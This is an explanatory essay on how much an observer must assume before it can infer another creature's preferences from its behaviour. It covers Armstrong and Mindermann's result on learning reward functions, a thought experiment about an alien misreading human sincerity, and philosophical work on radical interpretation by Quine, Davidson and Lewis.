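# How Many and How Strong the Assumptions Must Be Before One Species Can Interpret Another's Preferences

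## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Interpreting another species' preferences means using its members' behaviour to infer what they want. Pet owners do this casually, animal scientists do it with choice tests, and computer scientists do something similar when they write programs that infer people's goals from their actions. None of them can observe wants directly, and the behaviour they do observe depends on what a creature knows and how well it plans as much as on what it wants.

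Suppose someone spills sugar on a kitchen counter, and an ant on the floor does not walk to it. The ant may not want sugar, it may want sugar but not know that any is there, or it may smell the sugar but be unable to find a route up the cabinet. To settle on one of these explanations, an observer has to make assumptions about the other two. The observer can conclude that the ant does not want sugar only by assuming that it knew about the sugar and could have reached it, and can conclude that the ant did not know only by assuming that it wants sugar and could have reached it. The example comes from a reader of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, who thought that any sensible model of an ant should include the ant's own picture of its surroundings. That seems right, but the observer cannot see that picture either.

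Further observation helps, but less than one might expect. If the observer puts sugar an inch from the ant and the ant eats it, most people would conclude that the ant liked sugar all along and had failed to notice the spill. They would be assuming that the ant's tastes do not change with distance. An ant that wanted only the sugar within an inch of its head would have done the same in both trials. Neither trial rules out such an ant, though the idea is absurd and a biologist would be right to ignore it.

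People can be misread in the same way. They pass up profitable trades every day, and an observer who assumed they notice every opportunity would have to conclude that they do not want to be rich.

### Wants, behaviour and what lies between

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) precisely define the parts of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about humans and the programs that try to learn human goals, but their definitions apply to any agent, meaning anything that acts.

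A *preference* is what an agent wants, or ranks above something else, not what it does. A *policy* is a complete description of what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. The simplest mathematical version has a set of states (situations) and a set of actions, and the policy π assigns one action to each state. For the state "sugar on the counter, ant on the floor", the ant's policy assigns the action "stay on the floor".

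A *reward function*, R, is the usual mathematical way to represent preferences. It gives each action in each state a number (between −1 and 1 in this version) for how much the agent wants it. Doubling all the numbers, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's ranking.

The *planner*, p, is whatever turns an agent's wants into actions, so it takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything about the agent that affects how it pursues what it wants, including ignorance, false beliefs, forgetfulness, systematic biases, an inability to think more than two steps ahead, and whatever good sense the agent has. The name may mislead, since an ant that has never detected the sugar has not "planned" badly in the ordinary sense, but this scheme counts its ignorance as a property of its planner.

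A *decomposition* of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π. The competing accounts of the ant are decompositions of the same policy, "stay on the floor". One pairs a competent, well-informed planner with a reward of 0 for reaching the sugar. Two others use a reward of 1, one with a planner that has no information about the counter and the other with a planner that has the information but cannot plan a route.

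An observer chooses among decompositions by making a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about wants or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. That an ant's tastes do not change with distance is a normative assumption, though a mild one. People make such assumptions all the time but seldom notice, because they mostly make the same ones. Two strangers who see a man patting his pockets outside a locked door will agree that he wants to get in and has forgotten his key. Neither considers that he might enjoy patting his pockets there. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this sort of agreement as evidence. Humans routinely judge one another to be irrational and their judgements often match, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation.

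### Why prediction is not enough

An observer who can predict a creature perfectly may still not know what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by giving the observer the agent's whole policy at the outset, so that further watching would teach it nothing about what the agent will do. They prove that the observer still cannot determine the agent's reward function without assuming something about its planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy.

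A toy agent described in *humans have no values* makes this easier to believe. The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider controls a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn and switches to its other button each time the outsider presses X. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. That is H's entire program, and anyone who has read it can predict H without error.

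H might want B(0) pressed as often as possible, in which case X interferes with H and makes it act against its own wishes. It might instead want B(1) pressed, in which case H starts out under a constraint that X removes. Or it might want whichever button the last press of X selected, in which case it gets what it wants on every turn. All three readings predict exactly the same behaviour from H, but they differ in what would help it. On the first reading, an outsider who wants to help H should leave X alone. On the second, they should press X at once, and on the third, pressing it makes no difference.

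Prediction is enough for an observer who wants to keep ants off a counter, but not for one who wants to treat an animal well or act on a person's behalf in circumstances the person has never faced. The difference also matters to designers of learning programs, because a machine that copies a person's policy copies the mistakes too, while a machine with the right reward function could do better than the person at what the person was trying to do.

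In H's case, the observer is stuck even with full *internal access*, meaning knowledge of how an agent's brain or program works as well as how it behaves. Armstrong has argued on LessWrong that an observer who could simulate every particle in a human brain would also be stuck, because preferences are an interpretation of a system and not a further fact about it. One reader objected that people know what they want, so the information must be somewhere in their heads, and a perfect copy of the brain would contain it. The same reader later conceded that this doesn't solve the problem, since an outside observer would still have to decide which part of the brain counts as the part that has the wants.

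I think the objection deserves a little more credit than that.

An interpreter with access to a creature's brain needs one assumption, or a handful, to decide which part to read, while an observer without that access might need a great many. Armstrong accepts that access to the brain makes interpreting its preferences easier, since an interpreter can label one region as a pleasure centre and another as handling memory, and then needs fewer labels overall.

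### A few assumptions or many

If some assumptions are unavoidable, the next question is how many an interpreter needs. Armstrong raised this in a LessWrong post on 3 January 2022 about whether one species could learn to interpret another. The hopeful view is that an interpreter needs only a few key assumptions, and that a great deal of observation and anthropology will fill in the rest. The cautious view is that two alien species may need much stronger assumptions than anyone expects before they can interpret each other correctly. Armstrong leans towards the cautious view but does not claim to have shown it.

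These views are not directly opposed, because one is about the number of assumptions and the other is about their strength. An assumption is strong if it rules out many possible interpretations, even if it can be stated briefly. Suppose an observer starts with 1,024 candidate interpretations of a creature. Ten modest assumptions that each eliminate half of the remaining candidates will leave exactly one. A single assumption that fits only one candidate also leaves one, so it is as strong as the other ten combined.

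The obvious example is "they are like us", a single sentence that, among humans, brings in every regularity in what people want and in how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much that includes with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number (the last digits of a social security number, in the experiment they cite) shifts what people will pay for goods. A model of the human planner has to specify how strong the effect is, in which people and for which goods, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Psychologists have catalogued hundreds of biases. A human interpreting other humans gets a working version of all this by consulting their own mind. An interpreter from another species can't do this because its mind is too different, so it would have to replace the one sentence with a very long list.

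The sentence is vaguer than it looks, even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some subjects changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

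A short, strong assumption is very useful when it is true, but when it is false, more data can make the conclusions worse. Take *noisy rationality*, the assumption that an agent picks better options more often and that its errors are random, not systematic. Its standard form is one equation, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. Suppose reaching the sugar is worth 1 to an ant that likes it, and staying put is worth 0. If the ant is noisily rational, it will go to the sugar about 73% of the time, while an ant with no interest in sugar will go half the time. Now suppose an ant that likes sugar stays put in twenty trials because the sugar is too far away to smell. An observer who assumes that the ant is noisily rational and knows where the sugar is will calculate that the evidence favours indifference over liking by roughly 240,000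 to one. Another twenty trials with the same result would square that figure.

The fault there is *misspecification*, meaning that the interpreter has a wrong model of how wants produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption for humans, since it leaves no room for systematic bias. They find a bare preference for simple explanations too weak to pick out the right reward function. They hope that something between the two, "some minimal assumptions about planner and reward", will be enough when combined with sufficient data. Statisticians would then call the reward function *identified*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. This is the most exact form of the hopeful view, and it is demanding, because the assumptions must be true of the creature in question as well as few, and must leave only gaps that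 observation can fill.

### What it would mean for a mind to be unlearnable

Armstrong's post is about learning an alien *theory of mind*, the working knowledge that members of a species use to infer one another's wants and beliefs. The post distinguishes a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that an outsider could never learn an alien theory of mind, even with infinite time and perfect reasoning. The weak claim is that a clever, motivated outsider with plenty of resources and data could not learn it in a reasonable time.

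Different evidence bears on the two claims. A mathematical proof can establish the strong claim, and Armstrong takes the 2017 result to have done so for an outsider who brings no assumptions at all. But every real interpreter has some assumptions, so the weak claim is the one still in question. It depends on practical matters such as how much the creature does in view of the observer and how different their minds are. The weak claim also comes in degrees. An interpreter could misjudge a few minor tastes and still know the creature well enough to treat it decently, so Armstrong suggests asking how hard it is to learn enough.

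Much also depends on whether the outsider only watches or can hold a conversation in which the natives correct its mistakes. Experiment lies between the two and is possible even with ants, since the observer can move the sugar. Conversation seems to be much the richest source of evidence, because the outsider can ask someone who passed up a profitable trade what happened. But an answer such as "I never noticed it" is itself behaviour, and it settles the matter only if the speaker is honest, knows his or her own mind, and means by the words what the listener takes them to mean. Armstrong's post includes a story about an alien who goes wrong on this point.

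The post grew out of an argument with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in the comments under *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* They were discussing whether it would be enough for a well-meaning AI to ask people what they want. Shah compared the AI to a human, Alice, who wants to help an alien, and argued that she would make some mistakes but presumably no catastrophic ones. Armstrong replied that without the alien's theory of mind, Alice would only be projecting human assumptions onto what the alien did and said. Shah answered that she should learn it first and be very conservative until she had. Shah knew of the impossibility proof but still found it surprising that a very intelligent Alice would fail.

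Much here depends on whether Alice can be careful before she understands what the alien cares about. An example in the same post suggests that this is harder than it sounds. A machine normally has no reason to ask "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?", but the question matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. To know when to stop and ask, the machine must already know something about what people care about. Shah allowed for one kind of exception, an alien for whom the worst possible thing would be someone saying a particular word, but set it aside because such values seem so different in structure from human ones. They do seem different, but setting that alien aside assumes that what counts as a disaster for the alien will look at least roughly like a disaster to Alice. She would have to rely on that assumption from her first day, before she had observed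 much.

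## A thought experiment about an alien who studies humans

Armstrong had no alien civilisation to test these claims on, and he doubted that one would settle them, since people might only think they had understood the aliens. In his post, an alien studies humans instead, so human readers can compare her conclusions with what they know of themselves.

### The alien's mistake

The alien, whom Armstrong calls aAlice, notices that humans say different things depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they are emotional and have an audience, so she assumes humans are too. She treats what humans say calmly and in private as an empty social convention.

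She finds plenty of support for this. Some people write calmly that strong emotion is authentic, and she takes this as a truth they let slip while in their insincere mode. People also praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, while going out of their way to serve them. Their conduct fits the praise better than the mockery, so an observer who trusts actions over words would conclude that the praise is sincere. She explains the mockery as a ritual, perhaps one that helps subordinates bond.

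The alien knows that emotional public speech is full of contradictions, and she has several theories that explain them, carefully built from observation and experiment. She can also point out that calm private speech contains contradictions, which are much harder to explain with her theories.

Part of her reasoning is bad. If calm writing reveals nothing about what people want, then calm writing in praise of emotion reveals nothing either, and she should not count it as evidence for her view. But her point about flattery is fair, and a human visitor to a foreign court might well make the same mistake.

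### Why correction fails

If the alien only watches, she is unlikely to find her mistake. People do most of their careful thinking about what they want when they are calm and in private, so she ignores the statements that would help her most.

If she can hold a conversation, someone will probably take her aside and explain things calmly. She will give the explanation no weight, but she may well say she agrees, because she thinks calm agreement is good manners. The humans will believe they have succeeded. Out of the same courtesy, she will announce her real conclusions only in public and with great feeling, so it may be a long time before anyone realises what she believes.

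The humans also have to work out what the alien wants. An alien who wishes people well and believes their public outbursts might behave exactly like one who is merely whimsical and believes their private remarks. Her behaviour can be decomposed in more than one way, as the ant's could.

Suppose people eventually understand all this and decide to correct her in public, with tears and shouting. Other people will be shouting the opposite, and she has no reason to believe the correctors over them. She even has a reason to trust the correctors less, because they planned their outburst calmly and in private, which makes it seem odd and forced. She already knows that her rule is only approximate, so she refines it by adding that calm private opinions don't become more authentic when people express them emotionally in public.

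Armstrong points out that this refinement is true. It still makes the alien's error worse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each kind of speech is scored from 0, if it reveals nothing about what people want, to 1, if it reveals this fully. The correct scores are 0.1 for emotional public speech and 0.9 for calm private speech, but the alien has them reversed. She first gives the staged correction 0.9, as she would any public outburst. When she learns that staged corrections are exactly as candid as calm private talk, she lowers the score to 0.1. Someone with the correct scores would learn the same fact and raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. The alien goes wrong because she learns only that the two kinds of speech are equally candid, and she is already mistaken about how candid calm private talk is.

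The humans correcting the alien will at first give incomplete or wrong explanations, because people are poor at describing how they read one another and notice many of their own habits only when they meet someone who lacks them. These mistakes give the alien another reason to dismiss what they say. Armstrong mentions this difficulty as one reason anthropologists join in the life of a community and don't just question its members.

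### How the assumption screens out its own refutation

The alien's one false assumption is that people are sincere when emotional and in public, and insincere when calm and in private. She uses it to decide how much weight to give to what people tell her, including when they tell her that the assumption is wrong.

She need not be certain for this to happen. Suppose she puts the odds at 99 to 1 that people are not sincere when calm and in private, and someone tells her, calmly and in private, that they are. Perhaps 90% of people would say this if it were true, and perhaps 80% would say it out of politeness if it were false. The remark is then only 1.125 times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, so she would need about 39 independent remarks of this kind to bring the odds to even. If she thinks everyone is repeating the same polite convention, the later remarks will hardly change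 her mind.

Humans rely on an assumption of the same kind. In an earlier post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong describes a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet made by Bob. She may want money and expect to win the hand, or she may want Bob and expect to lose it to him. Most people would think they could find out which by watching how she responds to his flirting, what she does if she glimpses his cards and what she confesses to her closest friends. The alien would be inclined to discount the confession because it is private talk. Armstrong calls inferring human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because people share such assumptions.

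Some readers doubted that the alien was wrong at all. One did not accept that calm private speech was closer to their own values, and said that people sometimes use emotional excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back. Another thought the alien had correctly noticed that emotional public speech has more impact, but was mislabelling that impact as authenticity. Armstrong had already called the contrast a rough approximation. The alien's error may therefore be smaller than it appears, but a more accurate account would be no easier to get across to her, because a human would still have to tell her, either calmly or with feeling, that it depends on the person and the occasion.

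### Intelligence and caution

Rohin Shah had doubted that a very intelligent observer could fail, but aAlice is very intelligent. Armstrong suggested that she might predict human behaviour much better than humans can. She may know who will flatter the boss at noon and what that person will say about the boss at dinner. Correct predictions like these don't test her assumption, because an observer who took the dinner remarks as sincere would make the same predictions. Her intelligence mostly helps her think of refinements to her assumption.

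Shah questioned how likely such a failure is, and an invented case cannot answer that. Armstrong chose an alien who starts with nearly the opposite of the human assumption about the matter that determines whether anyone can correct her. An alien who wrongly assumed that humans hate music could learn otherwise by asking them. The story shows that an error can survive much observation and conversation, but not how many of a real observer's errors would be this persistent.

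Shah's advice to be very conservative at first does not help either, because aAlice thinks she has already learned the human theory of mind. Another reader expected an observer in her position to be so uncertain that she could hardly act. Armstrong replied that this depends on whether she has the right kind of philosophical uncertainty, because accurate predictions give her no reason to doubt.

An alien who kept both readings open would be safer. She could act where they agree and hold back where they differ. For example, she could feed people, since few ask to starve in either mood. She would have to think of the alternative reading, but humans keep suggesting it to her. But she would still not know which reading was right, and where they differ she could neither help people nor learn much from what they told her.

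### Trading with the aliens and watching their energy

One reader thought we shouldn't ask anyone about their preferences, because brains deceive themselves about what they want, so even an honest speaker would mislead. This reader would trade with the aliens or, if trade were impossible, watch how they spend energy. Every civilisation has to gather energy, whether by hunting, farming or surrounding a star with solar collectors, and its supply is always limited. An alien studying humans could notice that they exchange money for energy and many other things. She could then model that system and use it to model how human brains assign value.

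The proposal has an advantage, because the scarcity of energy is a fact of physics and should hold for any species. But how people spend energy does not by itself reveal why. A courtier who gives half his income in gifts to a king may adore the king or fear him. The alien's strongest evidence, how people serve the powerful, was already of this kind.

Armstrong objected that the method needs a very good model of human irrationality. Without one, people would again seem not to want to be rich, because they pass up profitable trades. The reader suggested pointing out such a trade to someone. If the person then makes it, it is reasonable to say they had not noticed it before. The reader admitted that it is hard to establish in general what people have noticed. Someone might have seen the trade long ago, made a better one and forgotten the first, or might have lacked the knowledge to make use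 of it.

Economists have run something close to this test. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that American employers run, at seven companies. The employers added money to employees' contributions, up to a limit. Employees over 59½ could withdraw their savings at any time without a penalty, so they could pay money in, collect the employer's contribution and soon take their own money back out. Someone earning $52,000 whose employer matched every dollar up to 6% of salary could gain $3,120 a year this way. Preferring to spend now rather than save could not explain turning this down, since the employee would have more money for either.

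Even so, between 20% and 60% of the older employees, depending on the company, paid in less than the limit. In the journal version, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011) put the figure at 36% for the average company, with an average loss of $507 a year.

At one company, the economists sent a survey that told a randomly chosen group about the money they were missing out on and explained that they could still access their savings. In the 2005 version, this group's contribution rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point compared with the others. In the 2011 version, the rise among those who completed the survey was 0.67% of income, which was not statistically significant.

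An alien who took this as a test of what people want might well decide that many of them do not care about money. Choi and colleagues concluded instead that these employees knew less about finance and about their own plan, and that they tended to put off other profitable actions too. They relied partly on survey answers to rule out the possibility that the employees already had all the money they wanted. Alice would have disregarded those answers because they are calm private statements. Choi and colleagues remark that some combination of unobserved preferences and information can justify nearly any choice. They looked for a case where the incentive was strong enough to exclude most such combinations, but they still needed to ask people questions.

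Another reader accepted that most people do not mainly want to be rich, and said that they care more about fitting in or keeping a pleasant image of themselves, which a good theory of mind should include. Armstrong answered that people also miss many easy ways of fitting in, and that a superintelligent conformist could fit in far better than anyone does. Whatever goal the alien assigns to people, they will pursue it imperfectly, so she will still need an account of their limitations.

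### Checking statements against facts

Some readers thought the alien should compare what people say with reality, not with what other people say. One suggested that the alien pick a fact people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements about it are more often accurate. A shopkeeper might tell a crowded meeting, with great feeling, that business has never been better, and that evening quietly tell his sister that he can't pay the rent. The alien could check his accounts to see which statement is true. After a few hundred such cases, she would have a measure of how accurate each kind of speech is that doesn't depend on her original assumption.

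The reader noted that experimental psychologists devise tests like this for a living. Armstrong replied that psychologists start with roughly the same theory of mind as other humans. To choose the shopkeeper as a test case, for example, they must already believe that shopkeepers want to hide their debts. The alien would need similar beliefs. She would also need a way to infer wants from facts, because financial records don't show whether an employee admires the boss. Even if she finds that people are accurate about money in private, she has to assume that they are also candid about their feelings in private. She could instead assume that humans tell the truth about facts in private and about wants in public.

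This proposal still seems more promising than trade. Its extra assumptions are modest, and an alien who rejected them would need different rules for facts and wants, with little reason except to save her original theory. If she had any real doubt about that theory to begin with, evidence from a few hundred shopkeepers should increase it. Armstrong's reply shows that the test needs assumptions, but not that it would fail.

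### A better starting model

One reader, who was thinking of machine learning, blamed the observer's starting model. A program's designer has to give it labelled examples of good and bad at some point, and the program would presumably also learn from those labels which kind of speech to trust. If the designer instead used a fixed model such as noisy rationality and got badly wrong results, the reader thought the obvious remedy was a better model.

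Armstrong had similarly proposed, in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, extracting the assumptions people already make about one another and giving them to the program. A commenter objected that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier, but did not think either task was impossible for researchers with internal access.

Starting with a better model is sensible advice, but it requires the interpreter to have good assumptions from the outset. It is also easier to follow with a program than with an alien. A designer can make a program trust calm reviewers over shouting ones without having to persuade it of anything. But aAlice arrives with her model already in place, and she will use it to interpret any labels humans offer her, because those labels are also human speech.

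## Philosophical arguments about interpreting a stranger from scratch

Armstrong's alien started with a false assumption about when people are sincere. Philosophers have asked what general assumptions an interpreter would need if she started with none about the particular stranger. They call this *radical interpretation*, the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings with no shared language or prior knowledge of the stranger.

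In a thought experiment that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine published in 1960, a linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at things, asking "Gavagai?" and noting when the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a speaker who meant "undetached rabbit part" would agree on exactly the same occasions.

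The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would show that the word means the whole animal only if the linguist has correctly translated "is the same as", which might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that any number of translations fit everything the speaker could say or do. The linguist settles on "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier.

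Quine's student Donald Davidson added that what people say depends on what they believe as well as on what their words mean. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter cannot know a stranger's beliefs in detail at the outset, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. This is possible because of the *principle of charity*, the assumption that the stranger is largely rational and believes and wants roughly what the interpreter would in the same place. If a stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter assumes that the stranger has noticed the rain, and concludes that the words are about rain.

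Charity can leave more than one interpretation open. If someone calls emeralds "blue", she may use the word to mean green, or she may be wrong about the colour of emeralds. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either account and stick to it. Others doubt that interpretation needs charity at all. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued that if it does, the worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world could not even arise, a result he considered absurd.

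### Lewis's problem

Quine and Davidson were mainly interested in language, but Lewis (1974) gave desires an equal place in *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and that we start with every physical fact about him. We know the position and charge of each of his particles, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. We therefore have his complete policy and full access to his internal physical state, which is more than any real observer could have.

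Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" and used the all-knowing interpreter as a vivid way to pose the question, not as a method for finding out about real people. The thought experiment is therefore a useful test of the hopeful view that observation can fill in whatever a few assumptions leave open. The interpreter already has all the observations, so only further assumptions could settle anything that remains open.

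Lewis takes the assumptions from common-sense platitudes, which everyone tacitly knows, about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to the senses and to behaviour. These platitudes define beliefs and desires, so nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits them. Lewis adds the factual claim that almost every human being has a set of beliefs and desires that fits, but he makes no such claim about other species. If nothing about an ant fitted the platitudes, then on this account the ant would have no desires to discover.

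### The six principles

Lewis lists six principles that the right interpretation of Karl must satisfy as well as possible, and says the list may be incomplete.

| Principle | What it requires | Does it concern desires? | Does it need language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, given the life he has led | Yes | No |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Yes | No |
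| Truthfulness | Karl and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly and expect it of each other | Only desires about speaking | Yes |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences | No | Yes |
| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes | Lewis expected a version for desires but could not state one | Yes |
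| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | Yes | Yes |

Only Charity and Rationalization apply to a creature that does not talk. Losing the other four principles matters less than one might expect, because in the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from Charity and Rationalization. At this stage the interpreter treats Karl's speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only afterwards asks what his sentences mean.

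The language principles may not hold even for a species that talks. Generativity probably does, since a creature with a finite brain can hardly learn its sentences one at a time. Manifestation is doubtful for a species like Alice's, whose manners require its members to agree calmly with things they do not believe. Truthfulness might hold only on some occasions, and the interpreter could not identify them without the theory of mind she is trying to learn. The Triangle Principle requires that our language can express what the other species thinks, which may be hard if that species thinks mostly in smells.

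Rationalization looks more promising. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter should attribute to him beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Raising it should have had the highest *expected utility* of all the things he could have done. To calculate an action's expected utility, multiply the value to him of each possible result by how likely he thinks it is, then add these up. Any creature that acts for reasons should satisfy this principle at least roughly.

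Charity is harder to extend to other species. The crude version is that Karl believes and desires whatever we do. Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences in experience. One way of learning from evidence must lead us to our beliefs and Karl to his, given our different lives, and one set of basic values must produce our desires from our beliefs and Karl's from his. This works quite well for an ant that has not noticed spilled sugar. The physical facts show that no trace of the sugar reached its antennae, so a charitable interpreter would not expect it to know about the sugar. But the interpreter has simply assumed that the ant learns as we do and shares our basic values, which is exactly what is in doubt.

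Lewis knew that upbringing changes people's values, and mentions that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. The principle therefore holds only approximately even among humans, and the differences between species are presumably much larger. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes a later paper in which Lewis calls a basic craving for a saucer of mud unintelligible. But lugworms feed by swallowing sediment, so such a craving might make sense in another species. Elliott says that Lewis would doubtless have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. An interpreter who allows this, however, needs another way to find out what the Martians' basic desires are.

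What counts as a charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three charitable people with different desires and beliefs will interpret the same person in three different ways. A human and a Martian studying the same ant could both be perfectly charitable and still disagree about what it wants.

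Charity, one of Lewis's two principles for beliefs and desires, is a more careful version of "they are like us" and nearly as strong an assumption. The two principles therefore give less support than they might seem to for the view that a few assumptions are enough.

### Karl and others of his kind

In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had treated Karl too much as an individual in the original problem. He argued that the interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's whole kind and then apply it to Karl.

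Lewis compares Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its circuits counts as storing a particular number because of what that state normally does in calculators of this model. Suppose a fault makes the state do something else in one calculator. Someone who examined only that calculator would have no reason to say it was storing the number, but we still say so because of what the state normally does in a 58C. In the same way, Karl might count as desiring fame because he is in the state that makes other people seek it, even if it never makes him do so.

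Studying many members of a species helps an interpreter separate what one of them wants from its individual failings. Suppose one ant never eats sugar, but its brain enters a state that leads other ants to eat sugar. The ant seems indifferent to sugar if we study it alone, but comparing it with the others suggests that it wants sugar and has something wrong with it. Such comparisons will not expose a mistake that all the members make.

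The interpreter also has to decide which kind to assign the creature to. An ant is a worker, a member of its species and an insect, and the best scheme for each group might give it different desires. Lewis conceded that sometimes nothing settles the choice, and that the creature's desires are then to that extent indeterminate. He also allowed that humans might differ so much inside that Karl's kind would contain only Karl and some of the ways he might have been. Interpreters of animals may instead be tempted to choose a kind broad enough to include humans, because we already know how to interpret humans, but this brings back the assumption that the animals are like us.

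### Why consistency is not enough

Because Charity assumes so much, it would be convenient to rely on Rationalization alone. The interpreter would then assume only that a creature's beliefs do not contradict one another, that it adjusts them to new evidence by the rules of probability, and that it does whatever its beliefs imply will best satisfy its desires. An ant or a Martian could be consistent in this sense without resembling us in any other way.

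Consistency rules out very little. A man who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract it. Years of staying dry under umbrellas ought to change the second belief, but he can keep it without contradicting himself if he was sure from the start that every dry walk would be a fluke. Philosophers call interpretations like this *perverse*, meaning that they fit the behaviour but nobody would take them seriously.

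Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an especially difficult case, the *bubble puzzle*, from a brief argument of Lewis's. Karl sees a box of banknotes beyond his reach, on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly into the air and he can catch them, and he does hit it.

The ordinary explanation is that Karl thinks he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. The perverse one is that he thinks the world behaves normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, and that he wants to be rich in a world like that but does not care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one.

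Some invented numbers show that both explanations work equally well. On the ordinary reading, Karl is 99% sure that the world is normal. He values being rich in a normal world at 10 and every other outcome, including anything that happens in a bubble world, at 0. Hitting the seesaw is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. On the bubble reading, he is 99% sure that he is in a bubble world and values being rich there, rather than in a normal world, at 10, so hitting the seesaw is again worth 9.9.

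Watching Karl for longer would not help. We can see why by sorting all the ways the world might be into cells, with two possibilities in the same cell if they do not differ in anything Karl could ever perceive or do. A normal world and its bubble twin share a cell, because they differ only where Karl's senses and actions do not reach. In the theory of choice that Williams uses first, the value of an action A is the sum, over all the cells c, of P(c | A) × V(c), where P(c | A) is the probability of the cell if Karl does A, and V(c) is the average value to Karl of the possibilities in it.

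Only these totals and averages affect what Karl does. An interpreter can therefore redistribute probability and value within a cell without changing any of his choices, as long as the cell's total probability and average value stay the same. New evidence doesn't change this, because it only eliminates whole cells.

Lewis's original argument fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted and which judges an action by what it would bring about. Williams repairs the argument by swapping whole hypotheses about the background to Karl's actions, as in the numbers above. Karl's choices still do not reveal whether he believes in the normal world or the bubble.

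The two readings differ a good deal in what would help Karl. The world is in fact normal, so if the bubble reading is right, the banknotes give him nothing he wants.

Nobody would seriously interpret a human neighbour this way, but similar questions about animals are more reasonable. Suppose a bird feeds its chicks until they leave the nest and never sees them again. It may want them to thrive for years, or it may care only about what happens in the nest. If the chicks' later lives never affect anything the bird perceives, both accounts can fit everything it does. Williams notes that the size of the bubble depends on how far an agent can perceive and act, so a stargazer's might extend to the stars. An ant's would presumably be tiny, and we could learn little from its behaviour about its attitude to anything further away.

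### Deriving desires from choices

Mathematical results called *representation theorems* seem to offer an interpreter more. They begin with an agent's preferences between options and some rules, or axioms, that these preferences must obey. One typical axiom is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. If the preferences obey all the axioms, there is a set of probabilities and utilities (numbers for how desirable things are) for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An interpreter might hope to observe enough choices to establish the preferences, and then calculate what the agent believes and wants.

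Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of the existing theorems can do this for a stranger. They start with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson both drew on. In that theory, preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. They illustrate this with Karla, who is considering two happy futures. Her career succeeds in both, but in one it snows in London in December, and in the other it snows in Copenhagen. The following numbers are invented, with 0 as the utility of learning nothing new.

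| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, first description | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Copenhagen, first description | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| London, second description | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Copenhagen, second description | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Karla thinks the Copenhagen future is more likely than the London one on the first description, and less likely on the second. An interpreter can get the second description from the first by multiplying each probability by 1 plus half the utility, and dividing the utility by the same amount. If all her original utilities are above −2, the interpreter can do this for everything Karla has an opinion about without changing the order of her preferences. So even someone who knew every choice she would ever make could not tell which description was correct.

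The ambiguity would disappear if Karla's utilities had no upper limit, so that for anything she wanted, there was something she wanted more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like that.

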